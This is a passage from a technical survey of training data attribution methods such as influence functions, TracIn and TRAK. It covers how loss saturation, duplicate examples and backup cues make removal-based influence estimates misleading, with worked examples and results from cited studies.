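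GAS did less well on a different test. *TRAK* used the linear datamodeling score, with models trained on random halves of the data, and found GAS indistinguishable from TracIn. It also measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and datamodel weights, which come from many thousands of retrained classifiers. The correlation was 0.03 for GAS, 0.00 for TracIn and 0.26 for TRAK. These results don't contradict the removal test, because finding a few important examples is a different task from predicting the combined effect of thousands. But they suggest that renormalisation mainly improves the top of the ranking.

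### Did saturation explain the failures on facts?

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) largely introduced the word "saturation" to the discussion of language models in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They built a benchmark, FTRACE, to test whether attribution methods can find the sentences from which a model learned a fact. They fine-tuned mT5, a language model whose earlier training data included all of Wikipedia, on sentences that state known facts. For each fact, the methods had to rank the sentences stating it above a few hundred distractors.

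The measure was the mean reciprocal rank, which is one divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, averaged over the queries and here multiplied by 100. The comparison was BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words, gives more weight to rare ones, and does not use the model.

| Method | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, fine-tuning checkpoints | 48.6 | 100 |
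| TracIn, pretraining checkpoints | 62.4 | |
| Similarity of internal representations | 64.3 | 99.6 |
| BM25 | 77.6 | 87.7 |
| Any sentence with the same answer | 14.5 | 36.5 |

BM25 clearly beat TracIn on the real facts. Akyürek and colleagues suspected that mT5 had learned many of these facts before fine-tuning, leaving almost no gradient for TracIn to detect. So they invented facts the model couldn't have known, about entities with names such as "entity-3300", and TracIn then scored a perfect 100.

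This comparison doesn't isolate saturation, although it looks like strong support for the saturation hypothesis. The invented facts differed from the real ones in other ways too. Each entity had four names, some with Roman numerals, and each relation had several paraphrases. Akyürek and colleagues did this to reduce the word overlap that helps BM25.

The other rows of the table are also evidence against a simple explanation. Similarity of internal representations uses no loss gradients, so a flat loss can't weaken it in the same way, yet it gained 35 points, compared with 51 for TracIn with fine-tuning checkpoints. Even the crude baseline that accepts any sentence with the right answer more than doubled its score. The invented facts were evidently easier to trace for reasons unrelated to the loss.

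The real-fact results exclude the most obvious cases of saturation because they cover only facts whose right answer was not among the model's top three before fine-tuning and that the model got right afterwards. TracIn still performed worse on these facts. Akyürek and colleagues point out that a model can partly know a fact even when the right answer is outside its top three, so some saturation may remain. The better result with pretraining checkpoints is consistent with this. Their experiments make saturation a plausible contributor, but they don't show how much of the gap it explains.

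Later work has made the gap harder to interpret. The TRAK method also scored below BM25 on the real facts. But when *TRAK* retrained the model with examples removed, removing the ones TRAK ranked highest reduced accuracy on the facts more than removing the sentences that FTRACE labels as correct. So BM25 may be better at finding sentences that state a fact without being better at finding the ones the model depends on. TracIn's low score may have been partly a problem with the benchmark, although this removal test used TRAK rather than TracIn.

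Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a newer test that rules out several forms of saturation. They trained small language models from scratch, so the models could not have learned the facts in earlier training. They then trained filtered models, leaving out the sentences that mention both entities in a fact, such as Paris and France, and many of the sentences that mention only one. They analyzed only facts that the full model had learned and the filtered model had not. They also scaled all gradients to unit length, which cancels the low-loss penalty.

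Even so, the methods recovered facts poorly. On average, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both entities for models trained on a general text collection, and at most 26% did for models trained on Wikipedia. The 26% should be read with caution because a sentence about only one of the entities counted as a miss even when the filter had removed it as relevant. Each setting also had only one training run. Still, a flat loss can't be the main reason for these misses, so handling saturation better would probably not be enough to make fact tracing reliable.

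### What takes the place of the true sources

When the examples that taught the model something score low, other examples take their place at the top of the ranking, even if they are similar to the query only slightly and by accident. Suppose a true source's log-odds gradient points in exactly the same direction as the query's, and the model fits the source with log-odds of 7, so that its factor $1-p_z$ is 0.0009. An unrelated example that the model gets wrong, at log-odds −1, has a factor of 0.73. If the two examples' log-odds gradients are equally long, the unrelated example scores eight times as high as the true source with a cosine of only 0.01 with the query. Random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically have cosines of about that size, and a large training set contains many badly fitted examples.

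The frogs at the top of the influence-function ranking are a likely case. Wang and colleagues report another, in which influence functions ranked a text about popular music second for a query about a military video game, possibly because the text had a large gradient.

Renormalisation prevents this kind of displacement but can cause others. Sindlinger and colleagues found that, in their Wikipedia models, 22% of the sentences ranked in the top ten were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to scaling gradients to unit length, because a single name makes up a large part of the gradient of a very short text. Kim and colleagues found that cosines can also be higher for examples that share an answer format than for examples that share content.

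Unexpected examples at the top of the ranking can still be relevant. In the same Wikipedia models, 66% of the highest-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. A sentence about Paris alone may well make "Paris" a more likely answer, and Sindlinger and colleagues consider the pattern partly reasonable because sentences with one entity are far more common than sentences with both. Finding out which of these sentences matter would require removing them and retraining.

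When displacement does occur, deleting the top of the list has little effect. Deleting the highest-ranked frogs would have left all 150 zeros in the training set, and the retrained network would presumably still have classified a zero as an airplane. Redundancy can produce the same result, but here the answer stays the same because the deleted examples had hardly contributed to it, and the data that did determine it are still in the training set, further down the list.

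## What happens when several examples teach the same thing?

The 150 zeros are a case of example redundancy, because they all taught the network the same thing. Redundancy has a standard mathematical description as diminishing returns. Let $v(A)$ be the fall in query loss that a set $A$ of training examples brings about, and let $B$ be a larger set that contains $A$. Returns diminish if a new example $z$ adds at least as much to the smaller set as to the larger one:

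$$v(A\cup\{z\})-v(A)\;\ge\;v(B\cup\{z\})-v(B).$$

If this holds for every choice of $A$, $B$ and $z$, then $v$ is submodular. If the two sides are always equal, $v$ is additive. If the inequality always points the other way, $v$ is supermodular, which happens when examples teach something only in combination. Guu and colleagues mention curriculum learning, where the order of the examples matters, as a source of such combinations.

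Real training data can contain both kinds of interaction at once. In the earlier example, four groups form two pairs, and the model needs one group from each pair. Two groups from the same pair are therefore redundant, while two from different pairs are complementary.

The kind of interaction also depends on what the researcher measures. Suppose two examples each raise the log-odds of an answer by 5, so that their effects on the log-odds add up. Their effects on the probability depend on the starting point. If the log-odds start at 0, the first example to arrive raises the probability by 0.493 and the second by only 0.007. If they start at −10, the first raises it by only 0.007 and the second by 0.493, so either example alone has little effect.

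### Removing one neighbour, then both

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, illustrate redundancy with a drawing of a two-class problem in which each class includes a pair of neighbouring triangles. Removing one triangle of a pair barely moves the decision boundary, but removing both changes it completely. They conclude that calling the triangles uninfluential is misleading, even though removing any one of them alone has almost no effect.

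For example, red points might lie on a number line at 0 and below, and green points at 3, 3.1, and 10 and above. If the classifier draws its boundary halfway between the closest red and green points, the boundary is at 1.5. Removing the point at 3 moves it to 1.55, and removing only the point at 3.1 doesn't move it at all. Removing both moves it to 5, so the classifier now labels a new point at 4 red instead of green.

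### What each kind of score does with copies

Influence functions are often said to split credit among redundant examples. The split comes from the inverse Hessian. If $c$ copies of an example supply nearly all the curvature in some direction, that curvature grows in proportion to $c$, so each copy's score is about $1/c$ of what a single copy would get, and the total stays about the same.

That argument holds the gradients fixed, though, and they shrink too as more copies improve the fit. In the earlier example with a ridge penalty, $c$ copies give each copy a score of $1/(c+1)^3$:

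| Number of copies | Score of each | Sum of scores | True effect of removing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.074 | 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.0046 | 0.023 | 0.486 |
| 10 | 0.00075 | 0.0075 | 0.496 |

As the number of copies grows, the group matters more and its summed score falls.

Ideal TracIn gives a higher score to whichever copy training used first. Karthikeyan and Søgaard also note this about their triangles. They retrained a small digit classifier on the same data in a different order. The top tenth of examples by ideal TracIn score overlapped by only 19% between orders, compared with 79% for the checkpoint form. Duplicates are only one possible reason for that difference.

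Checkpoint TracIn, gradient dot products and gradient cosines give identical copies of an example the same score, because each score depends only on the gradients of the query and of that one example. If one copy ranks at the top, so do the others. The hundred most influential examples can therefore all teach the same thing, and if someone deletes the top fifty, the model can still learn it from the other fifty.

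### Letting an example's effect depend on the current loss

Simfluence, the simulator that Guu and colleagues built, handles diminishing returns by predicting the query loss step by step:

$$L_t=\alpha_t L_{t-1}+\beta_t.$$

Here $L_t$ is the query loss after step $t$, $\alpha_t$ is the sum of the multiplicative numbers for the examples in that step's batch, and $\beta_t$ is the sum of their additive numbers. The simulator fits these numbers by linear regression and needs a separate set for every query.

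The multiplicative term accounts for redundancy by making an example's effect proportional to the remaining loss. An additive model has to assign each example an effect that doesn't depend on the examples before it.

For our ten copies without a penalty, the correct values are $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta=0$, and with them the simulator exactly predicts the effect of dropping a copy. An additive model fitted to many runs in shuffled order would learn that each copy lowers the loss by 0.05, so it would predict that dropping one raises the loss by 0.05, when the actual increase is 0.0000014.

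To test the idea, Guu and colleagues did 32 fine-tuning runs per task, each on 64 examples drawn from a pool of 100. They built the simulator from 22 of the runs and used it to predict the loss curves of the other 10. The results below are for T0, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on COPA (choosing the more plausible cause or effect) and RTE (textual entailment). The error is the mean squared error over all steps, and the correlation compares the predicted and true rankings of the test examples by final loss.

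| Method | COPA error | COPA correlation | RTE error | RTE correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, 10 checkpoints | 5.87 | 0.45 | 3.32 | 0.04 |
| Additive term only | 2.51 | 0.79 | 3.10 | 0.54 |
| Multiplicative term only | 1.56 | 0.76 | 5.82 | 0.60 |
| Both terms | 1.50 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

TracIn had the lowest correlations, even though Guu and colleagues rescaled its predictions using the true losses, which a real user wouldn't have. Using both terms worked best in this table, but not in every experiment. When the researchers fine-tuned all the parameters of another model, T5, on COPA, the multiplicative term alone ranked the final losses better than both terms together, with a correlation of 0.67 against 0.57. On Winogrande, a task about what pronouns refer to, using both terms cut the additive model's error from 7.06 to 0.91 but raised the correlation only from 0.26 to 0.38.

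The simulator tracks how high the loss is but not what the model still has to learn. Suppose a query loss of 100 consists of two parts of 50. Examples $a$ and $a'$ each remove one part, the same one, and example $b$ removes the other. After $a$, the loss is 50 and $a'$ does nothing. After $b$, the loss is also 50, but $a'$ brings it to zero. No rule based only on the current loss can predict both outcomes. Simfluence can learn that later examples tend to reduce the loss less, but it can't identify which examples teach the same thing.

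### Scoring pairs of examples

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* adds that missing information by giving each pair of examples a number computed from the curvature of the query loss. The influence function leaves this curvature out.

Write $u_i=H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$, so that removing a set $S$ of examples shifts the parameters by about $\delta=\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}u_i$. To second order, the query loss then changes by $\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top\delta+\tfrac12\delta^\top H_q\,\delta$, where $H_q$ is the Hessian of the query loss. Substituting for $\delta$ gives

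$$\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top u_i\;+\;\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}u_i^\top H_q\,u_j.$$

The single sum is the usual total of influence scores. The double sum is new, and its terms, $\kappa(i,j)=u_i^\top H_q u_j$, measure how similarly two examples act on the query. $\kappa$ is positive when both examples move the parameters in directions that affect the query in the same way, and negative when their effects oppose each other.

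For logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, $\kappa$ has a simple closed form:

$$\kappa(a,b)=(\sigma_a-y_a)(\sigma_b-y_b)\;x_a^\top M\,x_b,\qquad M=H^{-1}H_qH^{-1}.$$

Here $x$ is an example's list of features, $y$ is its label, and $\sigma$ is the model's probability that the label is 1. The last factor measures how similar the two inputs are. The factor $\sigma-y$ is negative for label 1 and positive for label 0, so two similar inputs have a positive $\kappa$ if their labels agree and a negative $\kappa$ if their labels differ.

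Suppose the inputs are $(1,\,0.2)$ and $(1,\,-0.2)$, the model gives each a probability of 0.5, and $M$ is the identity matrix. If the labels are the same, both examples push along the feature they share, and the combined push has a squared length of 1. If the labels differ, the pushes along the shared feature cancel, leaving only a push along the feature that distinguishes the inputs, with a squared length of 0.04. The curvature term is proportional to this squared length, and when examples are added, it reduces their combined effect. Two similar examples with the same label therefore have a smaller combined effect than their separate effects suggest. Two with different labels have a larger one, because the model learns from the pair where the boundary lies.

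The same pattern appeared in image networks. The pairs of classes with the lowest average $\kappa$ were visually similar, and the highest values came from pairs within one class.

Saturation also affects this method. The size of $\sigma-y$ is $1-p_z$, the same factor that shrinks ordinary scores, and $\kappa$ contains it twice. For two copies that the model fits with log-odds of 5, the product of these factors is 0.000045. Unless the inverse Hessian compensates, the method will detect almost no interaction between copies that the model has learned thoroughly.

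### Does the pair term help in practice?

The paper tested its estimates against retraining for six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression on handwritten digits to ResNet-9, a small image network. Each group contained an example and its nearest neighbours in the model's outputs, usually 400 examples in all. Adding the pair term raised the rank correlation between estimated and true group effects in every combination, by up to 0.67. Plain influence functions did well on digits, but their correlations were close to zero in the harder settings. Summed TRAK and TracIn scores did about as well as plain influence functions.

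Summed scores look much worse in these results than in those of Koh and colleagues, who found correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. This is probably mostly because the tests differ. Koh and colleagues used simple classifiers, and their groups ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the data, so a method could get much of the ranking right from group size alone. The newer test compares groups of equal size and includes neural networks.

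A larger experiment used the pair term to choose fine-tuning data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven tasks, the method picked 13,534 examples, or 5% of a pool of about 270,000. It added one example at a time and penalised candidates that resembled those already chosen. The comparison included RDS+ and NV-Embed, two methods that pick the examples most similar to the target task. GSM8K and AQuA are mathematics tests, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

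| Selection method | Average of seven tasks | GSM8K | AQuA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.0 | 46.8 | 24.7 | 56.5 |
| Highest influence scores | 57.3 | 19.4 | 20.6 | 48.7 |
| LESS | 61.2 | 41.8 | 8.8 | 62.1 |
| RDS+ | 61.1 | 58.4 | 24.7 | 52.2 |
| NV-Embed | 61.8 | 58.0 | 8.4 | 53.9 |
| Influence with pair term | 66.8 | 52.7 | 30.9 | 63.4 |

Picking the examples with the highest individual scores did worse than picking at random on six of the seven tasks, although GSM8K accounted for most of the shortfall. Adding the pair term, with everything else unchanged, raised the average by 9.5 points and gave the best result on five tasks. It took about 50 seconds of extra computation per task.

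Redundancy is a likely explanation, because in a smaller experiment with digits, the highest-scoring examples came from only a few classes, while selecting with the pair term gave a set as varied as a random one. But the pair term also includes each example's interaction with itself, $\kappa(i,i)$, which penalises any example that would change the model a lot, whether or not it resembles the others. The Llama comparison doesn't separate the two effects, so some of the gain may come from avoiding examples with extreme gradients.

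### Adding and removing give opposite errors

If the query loss curves upwards, adding up the influence scores of helpful duplicates overstates how much including the group lowers the loss and understates how much removing it raises the loss. Adding and removing the group shift the parameters in opposite directions, so the sum of scores changes sign. The curvature term in the formula is quadratic in the shift, so it keeps its sign and raises the loss in both cases.

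The asymmetry can be large, as the ten copies with the ridge penalty show. Their scores imply that adding ten more copies would lower the query loss by a total of 0.0075, which is impossible because the remaining loss is only 0.0041. The true fall is 0.0030, so the summed scores overestimate it by a factor of 2.5. The same sum underestimated the effect of removing the ten copies by a factor of 66.

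The rule may not hold for harmful duplicates. Removing them lowers the query loss, and curvature makes this benefit smaller than the sum of the scores predicts. But the parameters also tend to move further than predicted, which can make the benefit larger. Koh and colleagues found that the scores consistently underestimated the effect only for groups whose removal raised the test loss. The rule also depends on what is measured. It reverses for the probability of a very unlikely answer, because that probability curves upwards as the log-odds rise.

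### Amplification and cancellation

Knowing the exact effect of removing each example isn't enough to predict the effect of removing a group. In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) study this in linear regression, where exact formulas exist. They call it amplification when removing a group has a much larger effect than the sum of the individual removals, and cancellation when removing a group has less effect than removing only part of it.

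For $c$ identical copies, the effect of removing all of them on a prediction is

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. Here $h$ is the leverage of one copy, meaning how far the fitted value at that point moves when its own label moves by one unit. The ratio is always greater than $c$ and has no upper limit as $h$ approaches $1/c$. The ten copies with the ridge penalty have a leverage of $1/11$, which gives a ratio of 100. This matches the retraining results, in which $\theta$ moves by 0.0091 without one copy and by 0.91 without all ten.

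For points that aren't copies of each other, the outcome depends on their cross-leverage, which is how much the fitted value at one point changes when the other point's label changes. A small example shows every case. We fit a straight line to five points, at $x=-2,-1,0,1,2$ with $y=3,0,0,0,-10$, and look at its prediction at $x=0$, which is −1.4 with all the data.

| Points removed | Cross-leverage | Sum of separate effects | True change in prediction |
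|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | | | +0.40 |
| −1 | | | +0.34 |
| 2 | | | +1.70 |
| −2 and 2 | −0.2 | +2.10 | +1.40 |
| −1 and 2 | 0 | +2.04 | +2.04 |
| −2 and −1 | 0.4 | +0.74 | +3.07 |

The points at −2 and 2 have the largest separate effects, but removing both changes the prediction less than removing the point at 2 alone. The point at 2 pulls the right end of the line down and tips the left end up, so the point at −2 lies below the line. Once the point at 2 is gone, the point at −2 lies above the line, and removing it lowers the prediction. This counteracts the effect of the first removal, which is called cancellation.

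The points at −2 and −1 show amplification. Both hold down the left end of the line, and either one can mostly do so alone. Removing both makes the line swing upwards, and the change is four times the sum of the changes from removing each one separately. They are the most influential pair in the data, but they rank second and third when points are removed one at a time.

Hu and colleagues analyse a remedy that removes the most influential example, refits the model, scores the remaining examples again and repeats. In the example above, this adaptive method removes 2 and then −1, for a change of 2.04. That is more than the 1.40 from removing the top two, but it isn't the largest possible change, because the first example removed isn't part of the best pair. In experiments on concrete strength, simulated waveforms and handwritten digits, the groups chosen by the adaptive method were more influential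 on average than those chosen from a single ranking, at every group size tested.

If the effect of removing examples were submodular, this step-by-step search would at least be guaranteed to get within a fixed fraction of the best answer. Hu and colleagues argue that removal effects are unlikely to be submodular, and the ten copies are an example. Because each added copy contributes less than the last, each further copy removed has a larger effect than the one before.

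### What a small total can hide

A group's total score may be near zero because its examples all matter little or because strong ones cancel each other out, as Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groups Don't Move as One*. They propose also reporting the spread of the examples' scores, measured as half their variance. In their experiments, groups with a larger spread tended to have less accurate totals.

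The spread of the scores doesn't show whether examples are redundant, though. Ten identical copies have identical scores, so the spread is zero, but the total of their scores is wrong by a factor of 66.

Choi and colleagues also propose a corrected estimate that is more useful for duplicates. It sorts the examples in a group into clusters with similar effects on the parameters, then adjusts how far each cluster moves the model to account for the curvature that the removed examples supplied. For the ten copies, this gives exactly the right shift in $\theta$. However, the estimate still treats the query loss as linear, so it predicts a rise of 0.083 instead of 0.496. The pair term accounts for the curvature of the query loss but doesn't correct the shift, and it predicts 0.011. Using both corrections would give the exact answer in this example, where every loss is quadratic.

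In tests on three image classifiers, the corrected estimate predicted group effects better than summed scores did. The tests measured those effects using a modified objective that keeps the model close to its original outputs and parameters, so they don't show how well the method predicts the results of full retraining.

Another approach is to retrain a model on many groups of examples and learn to predict each group's effect. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, fine-tuned a small language model on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each, and trained a text encoder to predict which subsets helped which queries. Their method, AirRep, scores a group by a weighted average of its members, giving the most weight to those strongly related to the query. A group of ten copies of an example therefore scores the same as a single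 copy, which is right when one copy is enough.

AirRep's mean linear datamodeling score (multiplied by 100) across four datasets was 26.2, compared with 18.5 for the best gradient-based method. Some of that advantage must come from the trained encoder, so the result is only weak evidence for the averaging.

### How common are duplicates?

Raw web data consist largely of copies. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes removing them from its web collection in stages. Removing exact copies eliminated 66% of the documents and left 12.7 billion. A search for near-copies, which compares overlapping runs of words, then eliminated 24% of the rest. After repeated boilerplate text was removed, 9.7 billion documents remained, about a quarter of the original collection.

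These figures describe what the developers removed, but the data left for training can still contain a lot of redundancy. FineWeb, a widely used web dataset, was deduplicated one web crawl at a time, so copies from different crawls remain. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) reports that removing near-copies and then documents with very similar meaning eliminated about 80% of a FineWeb subset about manufacturing. That share depends on how similar two documents must be for one to be removed, and a narrow topic probably contains more repetition than the web as a whole.

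Curated collections can contain far fewer near-copies. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of 298,102 Polish documents from before 1918, in which the same kind of search for near-copies removed only 418 documents, or 0.225% of the text. But a later check of 2,944 documents found that about 6% shared at least half their content with the rest of the corpus, a kind of overlap that a search for near-identical documents misses.

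The redundancy in a dataset also depends on the model. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared the gradients of 1,000 web documents with those of altered versions, including translations into Chinese, French and German. In weaker models, the gradients of a document and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English documents. In more capable models they were consistently more alike, so a translation acts more like a copy.

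They turn this into a formula for the effective number of examples. If $n$ documents express $K$ equally common meanings, and $\rho$ is the average gradient similarity of two documents with the same meaning, the data are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

independent documents. With a million documents and 100,000 meanings, a model with $\rho=0.1$ gets the equivalent of 500,000 independent documents. A more capable model with $\rho=0.8$ gets only about 111,000 from the same data. The formula assumes that documents with different meanings have unrelated gradients, which is surely too simple, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

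Redundancy increases as datasets grow. Kazdan and colleagues converted 192 million already deduplicated documents into vectors that represent their meaning, and measured how close each document was to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. As the samples grew, neighbours got closer at a steady rate up to about 10 million documents, and much faster after that. In a collection of AI-written text, the same acceleration began at about 1 million documents.

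Removing a typical document probably affects a large model less than a small one, both because large models train on more data and because they recognise more of the repetition in it. More thorough deduplication would remove only the repetition that the developers' similarity measure can detect.

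## Can a model lose the data behind one cue and rely on another?

Copies of a training example make each other dispensable because the model learns the same thing from each, but examples with nothing in common can do this too. Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and the query is a review that contains both the word "dull" and the phrase "one star", either of which is enough to call it negative. If the model learned about "dull" from one set of reviews and about "one star" from another, a researcher can delete either set, retrain, and get the same answer, because the model can still rely on the other cue. This is called feature redundancy, where several different cues are each enough to produce the same output.

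### Two groups with nothing in common

Suppose group A is the training reviews that contain "dull", group B is those that contain "one star", and no review is in both groups. The model has one parameter for each cue, and it computes the log-odds of "negative" by adding the parameters for the cues that a review contains. Training on group A raises the "dull" parameter from 0 to 5, and training on group B raises the "one star" parameter by the same amount, also from 0.

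A training step on a group A review changes only the first parameter, and a step on a group B review changes only the second. The dot product and cosine between a group A gradient and a group B gradient are therefore exactly zero. The table gives the probability of "negative" after retraining for the original query and for a second query that contains only "dull".

| Training data | Query with both cues | Query with "dull" only |
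|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 0.99995 | 0.993 |
| Without group A | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| Without group B | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Without either | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the query with both cues, removing both groups raises the loss by 52 times the sum of the effects of removing each alone, the same pattern as with the two pushes of 5 earlier. Removing either group has little effect while the other remains, even though the two groups are completely dissimilar.

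The last column shows how this case differs from duplication. If the groups were copies of each other, either one could replace the other on every query. Here, group B can't replace group A on the query that contains only "dull", so removing group A reduces the model to guessing. Feature redundancy therefore depends on the query as well as the data, and a search for near-copies in the training set can't find it. The pairwise interaction term can in principle connect the two groups because it uses the curvature of the query loss, but that curvature is tiny at log-odds of 10. Even with the exact parameter shifts, a second-order estimate of the effect of removing both groups is 0.0027, while the actual effect is 0.693.

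Scoring each cue separately might work better. *Concept Influence* replaces the query's loss with the strength of a chosen direction in the model's activations. That strength doesn't level off as the answer becomes certain, so the method could attribute one cue to group A and the other to group B, provided the researcher already knows which directions represent the cues.

### Backup cues that training has not yet taught

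In this example, the model has already learned the backup cue. When the word "dull" is hidden, the trained model still assigns a probability of 0.993 to the query being negative. But a model can also barely learn a cue that is available in its data until it is retrained without the data behind the other cue.

For example, suppose group B is replaced with mixed reviews that contain both "dull" and "one star". Training on group A first raises the parameter for "dull" to 5. Training then continues on the mixed reviews, in small steps whose learning rates add up to 100. Each of these steps raises both parameters by the learning rate times $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the right answer. The model already gets the mixed reviews right because of "dull", so $1-p$ starts at 0.0067, whereas it would start at 0.5 without group A.

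| | With group A | Without group A |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds from "dull" | 5.43 | 2.64 |
| Log-odds from "one star" | 0.43 | 2.64 |
| Probability, query with both cues | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Probability, query with "one star" only | 0.60 | 0.93 |

Deleting group A hardly affects the query with both cues, because the model then learns much of the same information from the mixed reviews and also learns the second cue properly from them. Ideal TracIn credits group A with reducing the query loss by 0.686, about 300 times the 0.0022 increase from deleting the group.

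The last row shows a different error. A group A review and a query with only "one star" have orthogonal gradients at every checkpoint, so any score built from their dot products is exactly zero. Yet removing group A raises the probability on that query from 0.60 to 0.93. Group A affects the query only by leaving the model little to learn from the mixed reviews. A method can detect this only if it follows an example's effect through the later training steps, as the formula of Wang and colleagues does to first order.

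*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this phenomenon gradient starvation. It proves, under simplifying assumptions, that when every example in a class has one feature and only some have a second, the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one. It also describes a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs in which light intensity indicated the class. Tests on unmodified photographs showed that the network had not learned finer features such as whiskers, although the training images still contained them.

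*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows the same thing with points on a plane. The paper trained a network with 500 hidden units on two nearly identical arrangements of two classes. In the first, no straight line separated the classes, and the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. In the second, the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes. The network then reached a negligible loss using only the horizontal position and ignored the vertical one. These experiments are good evidence that a network can fail to learn a useful cue when another cue already fits the data. They don't involve influence scores or deleted examples, so they don't show how often this explains why removing examples has little effect.

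The difference between the two kinds of backup matters for explaining the existing model, but not for deciding whether to delete the data, because both look the same after retraining. In the first example, both cues contribute equally to the model's answer. In the second, "dull" supplies 93% of the log-odds, and the small effect of removing group A would wrongly suggest that the group contributed little to the answer.

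### Removing a grammatical construction

Grammar is convenient for looking for backup cues in real data because researchers can define a construction, filter it out of a corpus and train a new model. Misra and Mahowald did this in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) with phrases like "a beautiful five days", which put a singular article before a plural noun. They found 2,448 such phrases in a corpus of about 100 million words, or roughly one in every 5,000 utterances.

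To pass a test item, a model had to prefer the correct phrase to each of four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days". Guessing would pass 6.25% of the items. Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70%, and models trained without the construction still passed 47%. Misra and Mahowald checked whether examples missed by the filter could explain this by simulating a leak of 300 examples, using scrambled versions of the construction, and their conclusion held.

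Much of the remaining ability seems to come from related constructions. In "a few days is all we need", for instance, a plural noun phrase also behaves as a singular. When Misra and Mahowald also removed sentences like this, new instances of the original construction became 36.5% less likely on average, and removing an equal amount of other data did not explain the drop. Removing the related sentences mattered mainly when the original construction was already missing. This matches the two-cue table, except that the backup is only partial. Models probably learn this backup even when the original construction is in the corpus, since they have to predict the related sentences either way.

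Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, added data instead of removing it. They inserted sentences with invented words, up to 100 times each, into 16 million words of Wikipedia text and tested whether a small model learned how to use the words in seven grammatical phenomena. The model generally learned from sentences identical to the correct test sentence. In four of the seven phenomena, it also learned, but more slowly, from sentences with the same structure but different surrounding words. Sentences with a different structure mostly didn't help, and they reduced accuracy for transitive verbs.

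This result on indirect evidence is mixed, though others have cited it as negative. It doesn't conflict with the findings of Misra and Mahowald, because learning the properties of one new word from at most 100 sentences is a different problem from judging a new arrangement of familiar words after reading a whole corpus.

A side experiment by Oba and colleagues bears more directly on feature redundancy. The invented words in the main experiment were bare tags whose form didn't show whether they were singular or plural. For comparison, the side experiment also used word-like ones with ordinary plural endings. The table gives accuracy with no inserted sentences and with 25 indirect sentences per word. Results for the word-like words are averages over three sets.

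| Phenomenon | Bare tags: none | Bare tags: 25 | Word-like: none | Word-like: 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("this" or "these") | 47.0 | 76.2 | 89.8 | 87.6 |
| Subject and verb | 62.2 | 78.0 | 85.9 | 88.4 |
| Reflexive ("itself" or "themselves") | 57.5 | 72.5 | 81.3 | 91.1 |

For determiners, 25 training sentences added 29 points when the word gave no other clue and nothing when it did. The gain also shrank for subjects and verbs, and somewhat less for reflexives. Invented words that resemble real ones contain familiar word pieces as well as endings, so the ending may not be the only reason the gain shrank. Either way, the same kind of training sentence helped less when the model had another cue.

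### Removing the influential sentences outside the filter

Filtering out a construction shows that other evidence exists, but not which sentences provide it. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to look for those sentences. They trained five small language models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 phenomena from BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. For each phenomenon, they removed the 60,000 sentences with the highest influence scores, about 2.5% of the corpus, choosing only from sentences that a filter had not marked as direct evidence. They then retrained from the same starting parameters, with the data in the same order.

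For every phenomenon and every model, removing the sentences chosen by influence score lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The average extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences chosen for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points. Influence scores can therefore identify data that matter, at least in groups this large.

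The direct evidence stayed in the corpus throughout, so it was not a sufficient backup. Some phenomena had hardly any direct evidence, but five had at least 60,000 direct sentences, so Dai and colleagues could remove a random sample of that size for comparison.

| Phenomenon | All data | Without random sentences | Without direct evidence | Without top-scoring indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
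| Regular and irregular plurals | 92.6 | 93.1 | 92.3 | 89.9 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 73.6 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 64.2 |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Passive | 86.9 | 86.6 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Superlative quantifiers ("at least", "more than") | 74.6 | 72.5 | 71.3 | 40.1 |

This doesn't mean that indirect evidence is generally worth more than direct evidence, because the indirect sentences were the highest-scoring ones available, while the direct sentences were a random sample that left much of the direct evidence in place. The exception is agreement across a relative clause, where the sample made up 87% of the direct evidence. Removing it lowered performance by 4.5 points compared with the full corpus, and by 7.4 compared with removing random sentences. A model can evidently lose most examples of this construction and keep most of its ability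 to handle it.

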